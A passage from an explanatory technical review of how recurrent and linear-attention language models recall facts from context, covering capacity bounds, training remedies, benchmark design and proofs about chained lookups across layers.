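$$p \;\approx\; \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{S/m} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. For a vocabulary of 8,192, $2 \ln V$ is about 18, so accuracy falls to one half when the list has $S/18$ pairs. A state of 1,024 numbers reaches this point at 57 pairs.

The number of correct answers is $m$ times $p$. The formula gives a maximum of about $S/32$ for a vocabulary of 8,192 and $S/36$ for one of 32,768. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured the same ratios, although the match is partly luck. When the list is twice as long as the capacity, at $S/16$ pairs, the formula gives only about $S/40$ correct answers, while most of the trained models stayed near $S/32$.

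Extra bits per number help so little because the errors come from overlapping codes, not from rounding, which is why the formula has no term for precision. Storing each number in 32 bits instead of 16 would double the limit set by the Index argument but leave the interference unchanged. Most of the bits record the exact sum of all the overlapping pairs, and a single multiplication by the query's code cannot separate that sum into its parts. Interference also explains the gradual decline that Lindqvist and Orvieto saw as lists got longer, whereas a memory with a fixed number of slots would work perfectly until it was full.

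Koren and colleagues tested whether trained networks work this way. A trained model's state looks random, but projecting it back onto the vocabulary recovered the original table of keys and values. Removing the convolution eliminated recall. Across many sizes of code and state, accuracy followed the predicted curve. Full Mamba, with its gates and nonlinear functions, followed a curve of the same shape but handled about twice as many pairs. Larger vocabularies, up to 50,000 tokens, reduced recall somewhat more than the formula predicts.

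### Several layers

Most language models have dozens of layers, each with its own state. Koren and colleagues prove that in the simplified Mamba these states act as one larger state, whose size is the number of layers times the size of each layer's state. Each layer does a lookup with its own codes and adds the result to a running total. Every layer adds to the right value, while the noise differs between layers and partly cancels.

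Their experiments support this. Models with a total of 12 state numbers per channel all answered about 38 per cent of queries correctly on the same MQAR task, whether they had one layer of 12, two of 6, three of 4 or four of 3. Splitting a layer into several heads helped only when it enlarged the state.

If the $S/36$ ratio held across all 20 layers of Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models, the 2.6 million numbers in their states could hold about 73,000 pairs. Ordinary language-model training has not produced a capacity that large. When Koren and colleagues gave pretrained Mamba-2 models lists of random eight-letter keys and five-digit values, accuracy fell as the lists grew at every model size, from 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

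### Same state size, different results

Two models with equally large states can fail at very different numbers of facts. In *Direct access attention*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) found such a difference between linear attention and a selective state-space model modelled on Mamba, each with 8,448 numbers in its state. They trained one-layer models to recall between 8 and 512 pairs, with 64 distractor tokens between the pairs and the questions. Guessing would score 0.2 per cent.

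| Accuracy (%) by number of pairs | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear attention | 100 | 100 | 99.3 | 65.2 | 34.0 |
| State-space model | 99.1 | chance | chance | chance | chance |
| Direct access attention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Linear attention behaved roughly as the interference account predicts. Its accuracy fell gradually, and at both 256 and 512 pairs it was equivalent to recalling about 170 pairs correctly, below $S/32 = 264$ but of the same order. Dennis and colleagues estimate capacity as the number of heads times the length of a key, which also gives 264 in this setup. The two estimates agree only because each value here has 32 numbers. Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments with differently shaped tables support estimating capacity from the size of the whole state.

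The state-space model's accuracy fell from almost perfect at 32 pairs to chance at 64. Tripling its state raised accuracy at 64 pairs to 61.3 per cent, but accuracy was back at chance with 128. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a selective recurrence lacks an explicit operation that binds a key to its value. A training failure is at least as plausible, because interference causes a gradual decline rather than a sudden collapse. The experiment used a single random seed, the researchers' own reimplementation of Mamba, and one learning rate for every model, which may have fallen outside the narrow range that Okpekpe and Orvieto found recurrent models need. The result shows that a state-space model can fail long before its state is full, but does not measure how much the state could hold.

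Direct access attention, proposed by Dennis and colleagues, gets perfect scores by using a far larger state. Each head turns a key into a 12-bit code and stores the value in the matching one of 4,096 cells. A query with the same code reads that cell, so values in different cells never interfere. With 22 heads and 32 numbers per value, the table holds about 2.9 million numbers, roughly 340 times as many as the linear-attention state. At 512 pairs, it is larger than the KV cache of the matching transformer, but the lookup takes 1,694 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 2.1 million for full attention at that length. The table has a fixed size, so the Index bound still applies, but at a much higher number of facts.

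### What if each number had unlimited precision?

All the bit bounds assume that each number in the state has a fixed number of bits. In exact arithmetic, one number could store an entire text. Suppose a state $s$ starts at zero and becomes $(s + d)/10$ after reading a digit $d$. After the digits 3, 1 and 4, the state is 0.3, then 0.13, then 0.413. It contains every digit in reverse order, and exact arithmetic could recover any of them. Without fixed precision, a bound on bits therefore gives no bound on how many *numbers* a state needs.

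This objection matters little on actual hardware. A 32-bit number keeps about seven significant decimal digits, so the trick would preserve only the last seven digits. Zhou tries to exclude such constructions from the theory with a stability condition, which limits how much an update can magnify a small difference between two states. The digit trick satisfies this condition because its update shrinks every difference to a tenth of its size. However, the separate requirement that a compact state have a bounded length in bits does rule it out.

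In *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) answer the objection differently, with a lower bound, valid at any precision, on the number of real-valued entries in the state. In their prediction task, the model reads a stream of random vectors and noisy responses. Each response depends on one earlier vector and on hidden coefficients that stay the same throughout. To predict the next response, the model has to estimate the coefficients from past examples and apply them to the right earlier vector. In the hardest version, it has to identify that vector by content, much as a query identifies a key.

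Performance is measured by *regret*, the total extra squared error compared with the best possible predictor. If regret grows in proportion to the length of the stream, the model never stops making avoidable errors. Arda and colleagues prove that this happens on the hardest version of the task for linear attention of any fixed depth, however wide the model or long the context, and for state-space models whose gates are linear functions of the input plus a constant. Regret can grow more slowly with full attention, which uses a softmax, or with state-space gates that pass through a sigmoid, a function that squashes its input to between 0 and 1. However, a state-space model with sigmoid gates needs exponentially more width than softmax attention to achieve the same rate of regret.

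The Index argument covers every possible update rule at a given number of bits. The bound from Arda and colleagues holds at unlimited precision, but only for specified kinds of update, with sigmoid gates allowed only in the first layer. The bound might not hold for other updates or readouts, such as one that extracts digits.

### States that grow slowly

Because a fixed-size state can't hold all the facts in a long text, some designs let the state grow, though more slowly than a KV cache. *Log-linear attention* keeps several states, each summarising a block of text whose length is a power of two. After 100 tokens, for example, it has one state for the first 64 tokens, one for the next 32 and one for the last 4. Memory grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so 100,000 tokens need at most 17 states, and total running time grows only slightly faster than the length. By the Index argument,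 the number of facts the model can recall also grows only logarithmically, whereas the number in the text may grow in proportion to its length.

Published MQAR tests of this design are too small to show how much the extra states help. Amin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention*, tested up to 32 pairs in sequences of 128 tokens. Depending on the random seed, the original design either learned the task almost perfectly or failed almost completely. Its average accuracy at 32 pairs was 2.9 per cent in one set of runs and 60.9 per cent in another. Adding a small network that sets each state's weight based on the current token raised these averages to 57.9 and 99.6 per cent.

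*Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) replaces the usual $d \times d$ table with a three-dimensional one, which enlarges the state without making it grow with the text. It argues that forget gates and the delta rule improve how a model manages its state but leave the capacity of a $d \times d$ table unchanged.

*Memory Caching* (2026) proposes saving copies of a recurrent model's state as it reads, so that the model can use old copies as well as the current state when processing later tokens. Memory use then grows with the length of the text, and total computation lies between linear and quadratic, depending on how many copies the model keeps. In recall tests, the models with saved copies beat other recurrent models and came close to transformers, which remained the most accurate.

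## Does the gap come from too little memory or from how models are trained?

Fixed-state models might recall less than transformers because their state is too small to hold everything they may need later. If so, recall can improve only if the state grows. Another explanation is that the state has room to spare, but ordinary training doesn't teach the model to store facts and find them again. Better training could then help without enlarging the state.

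The Index argument proves that a state of fixed size cannot store a long enough list of facts, however well the model is trained. Researchers disagree about whether current models fail because they reach that limit or fail long before it for other reasons. One test is to change only the training and keep the state the same. If recall improves, the state had room for more facts.

### Loss on repeated rare word pairs

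Lindqvist and Orvieto trained five language models of about 340 million parameters each on 15 billion tokens of educational web text, in contexts of 4,096 tokens. One was a transformer with full attention. The other four used linear attention: gated linear attention, DeltaNet (which uses the delta rule), Gated DeltaNet (which adds one forget gate per head) and Kimi Delta Attention (which adds a separate gate for each key dimension). All five had the same layer structure apart from the attention operation.

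The researchers then measured loss on 16 million tokens of new text. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. If one model's loss on a token is 0.69 nats higher than another's, it gave that token about half the probability.

Lindqvist and Orvieto looked separately at tokens that a model can predict by recall. Suppose an article introduces a chemist called Ilse Brandvold and mentions her again a page later. The second "Ilse" is a strong cue for "Brandvold", but only for a model that can look back to the first mention. They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair that had appeared earlier in the same text and occurred at most 1,250 times per 10 billion tokens, so the model was unlikely to have memorised the pair in training. They also tracked second mentions of single rare tokens and checked whether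 the preceding token was the same both times.

| Tokens | Transformer's loss (nats) | Extra loss of the linear-attention models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 2.39 | −0.02 to +0.04 |
| Repeated rare pairs | 0.89 | +0.12 to +0.22 |
| Repeated rare pairs, at least 512 tokens apart | 1.45 | +0.33 to +0.56 |
| Distant second mention, different preceding token | 5.36 | +0.02 to +0.20 |
| Distant second mention, same preceding token | 2.41 | +0.52 to +0.85 |

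The models were nearly equal on ordinary text. The gap was largest where an induction head works best, which is when a rare token appears again at least 512 tokens later, after the same preceding token. In those cases the transformer typically gave the correct token 1.7 to 2.3 times as much probability as the linear-attention models did.

Only 1.7 per cent of the tokens were recall tokens. Even if a linear-attention model closed the whole gap of 0.22 nats on them, its average loss would fall by less than 0.004 nats. This is why the difference barely affects perplexity, and why standard training, which minimises average loss, puts little pressure on a model to improve at recall. That pressure varies with the share of recall tokens in the training text. *Zoology* had counted 6.4 per cent in the Pile, and Lindqvist and Orvieto found 3.8 per cent in a subset of the Pile with the tokenizer they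 used for their own models.

A model can even have lower loss than a transformer and still be worse at recall. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that compresses what it reads by continuing to train its weights on the text. It had lower loss than full attention at every position in the context, but full attention was far better at finding a passkey, a number or a random identifier in a long text. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) traces the retrieval gap to a few attention heads, or their state-space equivalents, that both transformers and state-space models rely on. Removing just one of them can badly lower a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, so a weakness in a small part of the network can look like a lack of general ability.

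### The same state before and after copy training

Lindqvist and Orvieto next gave DeltaNet and the transformer a passage followed by the same passage again, and measured how often each model correctly predicted the next token of the repeat. They used *teacher forcing*, where the model is always given the correct earlier tokens, even if it predicted them wrongly, so one mistake doesn't lead to others later in the copy.

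With passages of 2,048 tokens, the transformer got 95.4 per cent of tokens right and DeltaNet 56 per cent. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet fell to about 50 per cent, which is roughly what it scored when the first copy was missing altogether. It was predicting the text from its general knowledge of language and getting almost nothing from the copy it had just read. (The transformer also did badly at this length, with 33 per cent, because the two copies together exceeded the 4,096 tokens it had trained on.)

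Further training on copying raised DeltaNet's score at 4,096 tokens to the 99.8 per cent reported earlier. After more training on longer passages, it scored 98 per cent at 16,384 tokens and 77 per cent at 32,768. Its state stayed the same size throughout, so too little memory cannot explain the original score of 56 per cent.

However, DeltaNet's accuracy on text it had not just read fell from 49.4 to 22.4 per cent after copy training, because the copying task had replaced ordinary language modelling. A useful method would have to teach recall without losing so much accuracy on other text.

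### Adding recall to ordinary training

Lindqvist and Orvieto tried two changes to the last 20 per cent of training, leaving the architecture, the number of training tokens and the number of steps unchanged.

The simpler one, *sentence repetition*, copies spans of whole sentences, averaging 64 tokens, to later points in the same text until about 10 per cent of the tokens are copies. This raises the share of recall tokens in the text from 1.7 to 2.86 per cent.

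The other change gives more weight to tokens that need distant context. For each token, the model computes two probabilities of the correct answer: $p_{\text{full}}$, using the whole context, and $p_{\text{short}}$, using a window of at most 512 tokens. The weight $w$ of the token in the training loss is

$$w = \begin{cases} \min(p_{\text{full}}/p_{\text{short}},\; 5) & \text{if } \ln(p_{\text{full}}/p_{\text{short}}) > 1, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

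The token must also have at least 128 tokens of short context before it, so that it doesn't get extra weight just because its window has just begun. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 with the full context and 0.15 with the short one, the token counts four times. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.15, it counts once, because a doubling is below the threshold of about 2.7. When Lindqvist and Orvieto added this threshold to an existing method, LongCE, the increase in held-out loss fell from 0.087 to 0.033 nats, with nearly the same gain in recall. They acknowledge that the rule can strengthen recall that the model already does to some extent, but gives no extra weight where the model has not yet learned to use a distant cue.

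They tested the models on two groups of benchmarks. In document extraction, the model reads a web page or a regulatory document and returns a requested detail. In question answering, it completes an answer using a supporting passage. The table gives the results for the transformer and for Kimi Delta Attention, the best of the four linear-attention models.

| Model and training | Extraction (%) | Question answering (%) | Perplexity |
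|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Delta Attention, standard | 21.0 | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| with sentence repetition | 31.1 | 30.7 | 28.2 |
| with reweighting | 29.5 | 35.2 | 29.2 |
| with both | 39.1 | 35.1 | 29.7 |
| with both throughout training | 48.9 | 36.2 | 29.6 |
| Transformer, standard | 52.1 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| with both | 65.4 | 36.1 | 32.8 |

Averaged over all four linear-attention models, the two changes together raised extraction by 18.5 points and question answering by 5.2, and raised perplexity by 2.0 from a starting level of about 30. When the researchers increased repetition, aiming for 58 per cent copied tokens instead of 22, recall was worse and ordinary loss was higher. Introducing repetition earlier in training helped much more. In a smaller, 62-million-parameter model, repetition during the last tenth of training raised accuracy on a recall test by 8.0 points, while the same share of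 repetition from the first step raised it by 21.4 points. Ordinary loss rose by the same amount in both cases.

With both changes, all four linear-attention models had lower loss on distant repeated pairs than the transformer with standard training. But the transformer also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Between models trained the same way, the gap shrank by roughly a third, from 0.33–0.56 nats to 0.22–0.34. For repeats less than 512 tokens apart, the gap hardly changed.

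Better training therefore removed only part of the difference. A shortage of memory is unlikely to explain the rest, since a single layer with this state size recalled more than 3,000 pairs after dedicated training, and the contexts here were only 4,096 tokens long. Softmax attention may make exact matching easier to learn because it can single out one token, whereas linear attention blends several.

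### Earlier remedies

Two studies from 2024 had already tried to improve recall without enlarging the state. In *Birdie*, Blouir, Smith and colleagues (2024) argued that predicting the next token rarely requires long-range retrieval, because nearby words are usually enough and developers commonly remove repeated text from training data. They trained Hawk, a recurrent model with a forget gate, on a mixture of other tasks, such as copying a passage, restoring shuffled or masked text, and returning the words between two markers. A small network adjusted the mixture during training according to which tasks were helping. The models also read the prompt in both directions.

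The models had to look up numbers in a phone book of 750 to 800 entries, about 16,000 tokens long. After brief fine-tuning on the task, the 1.4-billion-parameter Hawk with Birdie training always found a single requested number. The version trained only on next-token prediction did poorly even after a search for better training settings. When asked for up to 32 numbers at once, the Birdie model became less accurate, while the transformers stayed accurate.

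On SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, Birdie raised Hawk's score from 16.6 to 55.8 per cent and the transformer's from 63.6 to 76.1. Hawk reached only 27.2 per cent without reading the prompt in both directions, so most of its gain on SQuAD depended on doing so. Blouir and colleagues add that their models were small, that the results might not hold at larger scale, and that their early attempts to apply this training to already pretrained models failed.

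In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) changed only the prompt, repeating the document and the question before asking for the answer. The model has therefore already seen the question when it reads the document a second time. The repetition raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across 16 recurrent models and six tasks.

Transformers gained almost as much, although their KV cache already held the whole document. A 1.3-billion-parameter transformer rose from 47.8 to 57.8 per cent, and a Mamba model of the same size, trained on the same data, rose from 34.7 to 46.5 per cent. The gap between them narrowed only from 13.1 to 11.3 points. The transformer's gain can't have come from easing a memory shortage, so that probably explains only part of Mamba's gain.

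Arora and colleagues also built a linear-attention model that reads the prompt in both directions, within a window of 1,024 tokens. It averaged 49.5 per cent on the recall benchmarks, compared with 51.4 for a transformer and 36.8 for Mamba. On regulatory documents cut to 2,000 tokens, well over the window's length, it scored 55.2 per cent, while the transformer scored 79.7.

Yarden and colleagues showed in their phone-book experiments that knowing the question in advance isn't always enough either. They also swapped the write strengths for the ten digits of the phone number between runs with and without the word "target" in front of the right entry. Giving the unmarked run the marked run's write strengths raised its accuracy nearly to the marked run's level, and the reverse swap lowered accuracy to the unmarked level. With the marker, the network's internal vectors showed within one or two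 layers that the entry was relevant, instead of after nearly ten. The delay without the marker is a third possible cause of poor recall, and Yarden and colleagues attribute it to both architecture and training.

### Learning rates and fair comparisons

Some reported failures come from training settings that suit transformers better than recurrent models. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto's study of learning rates, covers more than 3,000 training runs and about 20,000 GPU hours. Mamba and Hyena (a sub-quadratic design built on long convolutions) scored near zero on MQAR at most learning rates and almost perfectly at a few. The learning rates tried in *Zoology* could have missed that narrow range. With a finer search, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its width, where it had previously seemed to fail.

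Mamba-2 was only slightly more stable than Mamba, but DeltaNet was about as robust as full attention. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that decay causes the instability. Mamba multiplies its state by a factor below 1 at every token, which also shrinks the training signal passed back from an answer to a distant fact. DeltaNet has no such decay. Both tasks in the study are synthetic, and the researchers say they have not yet tested whether the same instability affects full language models.

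The study also shows how much depends on which models a researcher chooses to compare. Jelassi and colleagues had compared Mamba and transformers with similar numbers of parameters. Okpekpe and Orvieto repeated the copying task with several shapes of network:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 | 100 |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 | 0 |
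| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 | 16 |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 | 100 |

The deep and the wide Mamba had the same number of parameters, but only the wide one learned to copy. If both had the same number of state entries per channel, the deep model had about 45 per cent more total memory, so its low score is better evidence of a training problem than of a memory limit.

Transformers, by contrast, do better with more layers. A one-layer transformer scored 2 per cent on MQAR, while a one-layer Mamba scored 99. Adding a short convolution raised the transformer's score to 99, and two ordinary transformer layers also solve the task. Single-layer comparisons can therefore favour recurrent models, just as comparisons of deep, narrow networks can favour transformers.

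Models matched by parameter count also have very unequal memories. In the 340-million-parameter models, the transformer's cache holds 64 times as many numbers as the fixed state once the context reaches 4,096 tokens. Comparing such models shows which recalls more for the same number of weights, but not which uses its memory better. To find that out, a researcher has to vary the weights while holding the state fixed, as in the experiments behind the $S/32$ rule.

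Two states of the same size may not offer the same usable memory. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single layer of Kimi Delta Attention to copy random tokens and found that 43.7 per cent of its key dimensions lost half their contents in less than one token. Only about 72 of the 128 dimensions in each head kept information for long. Setting every forget gate to 1 after training, to stop this decay, cut accuracy from 48.5 to 0.4 per cent because the rest of the layer had adapted to the gates.

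### How the choice of test changes the result

The same pair of models can look nearly equal or far apart depending on how the question is posed. Lindqvist and Orvieto showed this with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents. They replaced the answer in each document with a random substitute, such as "Syrup Check" for "David Bowie", so that a model could give the substitute only by using the document.

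With the usual prompt, which rephrases the question as a sentence to complete, the transformer gave the substitute 16.4 per cent of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 14.4 per cent. The researchers then prompted the models with the four words that came just before the answer in the document, such as "Goblin King (played by". The transformer rose to 73.8 per cent and Kimi Delta Attention to 60.3 per cent, which widened the gap from 2 points to 13.5.

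The difference did not show with the usual prompt because both models often answered from what they had learned in training. After the substitution, Kimi Delta Attention still gave the original answer 14.6 per cent of the time, about as often as it did with no document. The four-word prompt requires the kind of match that full attention is very good at.

Document length matters as well. The TriviaQA passages average about 350 tokens, and the regulatory documents in the FDA benchmark about 2,300. On FDA, even with the four-word prompt, Kimi Delta Attention scored 14.3 per cent and the transformer 69.5. The two changes to training raised Kimi Delta Attention to 58.2 per cent without a larger state, so too little memory does not explain most of the gap.

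Needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which the model must retrieve one fact hidden in a long stretch of irrelevant text, are even more sensitive. Lindqvist and Orvieto used three such tests from RULER, a collection of long-context tasks, and added a fourth. The hidden facts were numbers, random identifiers or pairs of words. The table shows the average accuracy of Kimi Delta Attention at context lengths of about 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. In the first three columns, the model had to write the complete answer itself. The teacher-forcing score excludes the word pairs and is the share of single tokens the model predicted correctly.

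| Training | Standard prompt | Colon added at the end | Exact preceding words | Teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.2 | 45.9 | 53.1 | 91.9 |
| Both changes, last 20% | 39.3 | 51.7 | 66.8 | 95.9 |
| Both changes throughout | 54.4 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 98.1 |

One model can thus score 37 or 92 per cent on the same hidden facts, partly because a long answer gives many chances for error. If a random identifier takes 30 tokens and the model gets each one right 97 per cent of the time, it will get the whole identifier right only 40 per cent of the time. At 2,000 tokens, Kimi Delta Attention got 97 per cent of identifier tokens right and 38 per cent of complete identifiers.

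Free generation also fails erratically. After recall training from the start, Kimi Delta Attention found numbers hidden in essays 99 per cent of the time at 2,000 tokens, 40 per cent at 4,000 and 97 per cent at 8,000. Under teacher forcing, where the model is given the correct preceding tokens at each step, it scored 100, 95 and 100 per cent. A memory limit would not produce a dip at the middle length, so the problem was mostly in writing out the answer.

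The update rule can matter more than the size of the state. When the haystack was a few sentences repeated, gated linear attention with standard training found the needle 10 per cent of the time at 2,000 tokens and never at 8,000. The three models with the delta rule scored at least 87 per cent at every length. Under the delta rule, a repeated sentence mostly overwrites its earlier copy, whereas gated linear attention keeps adding new copies until they drown out the needle.

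### Longer contexts with the same state

The two explanations lead to different predictions for a fixed-size state as the text gets longer. If memory is the limit, the number of facts a model can recall levels off, and from then on accuracy falls roughly by half each time the number of facts doubles. A larger state should raise that limit, but more training should not. The model should have little trouble recalling a single passkey from filler text of any length, provided it can tell that the passkey matters. If training is the limit, accuracy should start to fall near the length of the training texts, even when the state has little to store, and training on longer texts should delay the drop.

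In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested Mamba-2 models trained on contexts of about 8,000 tokens. All but the smallest found a five-digit passkey almost perfectly within that length and did poorly or failed completely beyond 16,000 tokens. Larger models, which have larger states, coped worse with texts longer than their training contexts. Beyond the limit, the models failed to retrieve even passkeys they had just read, although five digits take only about 17 bits to store.

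Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had never learned to forget. Training texts of 8,000 tokens didn't fill the state, so the models could keep everything without penalty. Some heads still held the first token at over 99.7 per cent of its original strength after 8,000 tokens. On longer texts, old material kept piling up and interfered with everything else. The researchers made a model forget more, without retraining it, by multiplying its retention factor by 0.9999 at every token and its write strength by 0.75. Its next-token loss then rose much less on long texts, but its predictions on short texts became somewhat worse.

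They then trained models with different state sizes and found that the training length needed to learn forgetting grows in proportion to state size. The longest context in which a model could find a passkey grew exponentially with state size. After further pretraining, a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters found passkeys almost perfectly in contexts of 256,000 tokens, better than transformers of similar size. Memory still matters in this account, because the state's capacity determines how long the training texts must be.

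*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) reports a similar dependence on training. Versions of this fixed-state model with the same architecture but different training data behaved differently on texts longer than their training contexts. Fine-tuning on long texts restored the ability to handle such texts in versions that had lost it.

Distance alone can also weaken recall. Wang, Cai and colleagues (*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, 2025) prove that in a state-space layer whose decay factors are all below 1, an earlier token's influence on the output falls exponentially with distance. They also hid a false statement in long documents, so that models could not answer from general knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter Mamba-Codestral found the statement more often near the end of the document than near the beginning, while Mistral, a transformer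 of similar size, did equally well at every position.

The theorem doesn't give the distance at which the loss becomes serious, because that depends on the largest decay factor. The influence of a token halves about every 700 tokens if the factor is 0.999, and about every 69,000 if it is 0.99999. The weights determine the factor, so recency bias depends partly on training and on the initial weights. Wang and colleagues also improved recall by changing the architecture. They set one channel's decay to exactly 1, so its contents never decay, and another's to 0, so it never mixes in old tokens.

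Transformers can also fail beyond their training length. *DiffuMamba* (2025) compares models with 1.3 billion parameters that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. All found passkeys almost perfectly within the 1,024 tokens they had trained on, and beyond that length the Mamba-based models declined more slowly than the transformer. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying experiments, the transformer fell to 3 per cent at 8,192 tokens, twice its longest training passage, while DeltaNet still scored 62 per cent at 16,384. Transformers keep the full text in their cache at these lengths, so a sudden failure just past the training length doesn't show that a model has run out of memory.

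A passkey test requires recalling only one fact however long the text is, so it is a poor measure of the memory limit. Texts full of facts are a better test. After dedicated training, one layer of the 340-million-parameter models recalled 3,442 pairs, which would correspond to about 69,000 tokens of text with one new fact every 20 tokens. If the capacities of all 20 layers add up, the limit would be well over a million tokens.

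RULER includes two tests in which the filler text is made up of other key–value sentences, so every line is a possible answer. The transformer scored up to 99 per cent on one and 62 per cent on the other when the prompt gave the exact preceding words. None of the four linear-attention models, with or without recall training, answered more than a handful correctly, even at the shortest length of 2,000 tokens. A text that long contains perhaps a hundred such sentences, far fewer than a single layer can learn to recall.

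## Why is a chain of lookups harder than a single one?

In a single lookup, the question contains the key. For example, "Where was Ines born?" shares a name with the line of text that answers it. "Where was Ines's father born?" may not share a name with its answer, because the second lookup needs her father's name, which the model gets only from the first. The two lookups therefore have to happen one after the other.

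*Function composition* is the formal version of such questions. The text gives two tables, $g$ and $f$, and a starting key $x$, and the model has to return $f(g(x))$. Here is an example with eight entries in each table:

| Key | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ (father) | 5 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| $f$ (birthplace) | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

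If the starting key is 3, $g$ maps it to 8 and $f$ maps 8 to 5, so the father of person 3 is man 8, who was born in town 5. With $K$ tables in a row, the task is called *K-function composition*. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) introduced the two-table version to test transformers. In its example, the model must find the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father from one sentence that names the father and another that gives his birthday.

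A chain of lookups can take little memory. If the starting key comes first and the tables follow in the order of use, a person has to write down only the current key (3, then 8, then 5) and keep count of the rows. The Index argument shows that a model must store every fact when the question comes last, so it doesn't apply here, but a single state-space layer can still fail.

### Why one layer is not enough

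A state-space layer updates its state using a matrix and a vector that depend on the current token but not on what the state contains. As the layer reads table $f$, it should store only row 8, but the number 8 is in the state, so it cannot affect which row the layer stores. The layer's only alternative is to encode much of $f$ in the matrices and vectors themselves.

Zubić, Soldá and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *Limits of Deep Learning* with a proof involving three people. Grace has table $g$, Faye has table $f$, and all three know the starting key $x$. Grace and Faye cannot talk to each other. Each sends Xavier one message, and he has to find $f(g(x))$ from the two messages.

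1. Grace runs the layer over $x$ and $g$ and sends Xavier the resulting state.
2. Faye doesn't have that state, but she can multiply out the updates for her whole table into one matrix and one vector. She sends Xavier both, which takes $d^2 + d$ numbers of $p$ bits each for a state of $d$ numbers.
3. Xavier applies Faye's matrix and vector to Grace's state, feeds in the question and reads off the answer.

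Faye doesn't know $g(x)$, so her message has to work for every row that Xavier might need. As in the Index argument, that takes enough bits to describe her whole table, which is $n \log n$ for $n$ rows with $n$ possible values each. If the message is $R$ bits too short, Xavier errs with probability at least $R/(3n\log n)$, on average over random tables. So if

$$(d^2+d)\,p \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, n\log n,$$

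the layer gives a wrong answer at least one time in six. The bound is close to the best possible, as Peng and colleagues point out. Faye could use half the bits to send half the rows, and Xavier would then err at most half the time.

For a table of 4,096 rows and a layer that uses 16-bit numbers, $\log n = 12$ (base two, because the proof measures information in bits), so a full table takes 49,152 bits. The limit on the summary is half of that, which is 24,576 bits or 1,536 numbers. A state of 38 numbers has a summary of 1,482 numbers, which is below the limit, and a state of 39 has one of 1,560, which is above it. Every layer with a state of up to 38 numbers therefore errs at least a sixth of the time. (With the natural logarithm, the cutoff would be 32 instead of 38.) The bound disappears when the state reaches 55 numbers.

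Those states are tiny, but the count assumes a full $d \times d$ matrix. In Mamba, each entry of the state decays separately without mixing with the others, so only the diagonal of the matrix matters and Faye has to send only $2d$ numbers. The same argument then gives an error of at least one in six for every state of up to 767 numbers, and the bound disappears at 1,536. Even 1,536 is well below the 131,072 numbers that each layer of Lindqvist and Orvieto's linear-attention models holds, so for tables of ordinary length the one-layer theorem limits only small layers.

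A single layer of full attention has the same weakness. At the question, each head computes a weighted average of values, and Faye's rows affect it only through one vector, their part of the numerator, and one number, their part of the denominator. Peng and colleagues prove that a layer with $H$ heads of $d$ dimensions and $p$-bit numbers therefore fails on tables of $n$ rows if $H(d+1)p < n \log n$. With 8 heads of 128 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, Faye's message has 16,512 bits, about a third of what the 4,096-row table needs, and the layer errs at least 22 per cent of the time. The KV cache contains every row of both tables, but the layer reads it only once, with a query that cannot depend on $g(x)$.

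### One more layer for each table

A second layer can use what the first has found. In their work on multi-layer models, Zubić and colleagues construct a state-space model with $K+1$ layers that composes $K$ functions exactly and stores a single number in each layer. For the example above it needs three layers:

1. Layer 1 stores the starting key, 3.
2. While $g$ goes past, layer 1 compares each row number with its stored key. It outputs 8 at row 3 and 0 at every other row. Layer 2 adds up these outputs, so it holds 8 at the end of the table.
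3. While $f$ goes past, layer 2 outputs 5 at row 8 and 0 elsewhere, and layer 3 adds these up to get 5.

A layer can make the comparison because its output can depend on both its state and the current token. It can't write the result back into its own state, but the next layer can store it, so each lookup requires a layer.

Zubić, Soldá and colleagues had conjectured in 2024 that a fixed number of layers could not handle composition chains of any length. The later paper proves a version of this. If an $L$-layer state-space model composes $L+3$ functions on tables of $N$ rows, with at most a one-third chance of error, then

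$$d^2 p \;=\; \Omega\!\left(\frac{N}{L^3}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". Four more layers would be enough to solve the same task with one number per layer.

### Players who pass summaries in rounds

The proof extends the story of Faye, Grace and Xavier to $K$ players in a row. Player 1 has the starting key and the first table, player 2 has the second table, and so on. Each round of messages corresponds to one layer of the network:

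1. Each player multiplies out the effect of their own table on the layer's state and sends the resulting matrix and vector to all later players.
2. Each player combines the summaries from the earlier players and so works out what the state was when it reached their table.
3. From that state, each player computes the layer's outputs at their own tokens. These are the inputs to the next layer, so the next round can begin.

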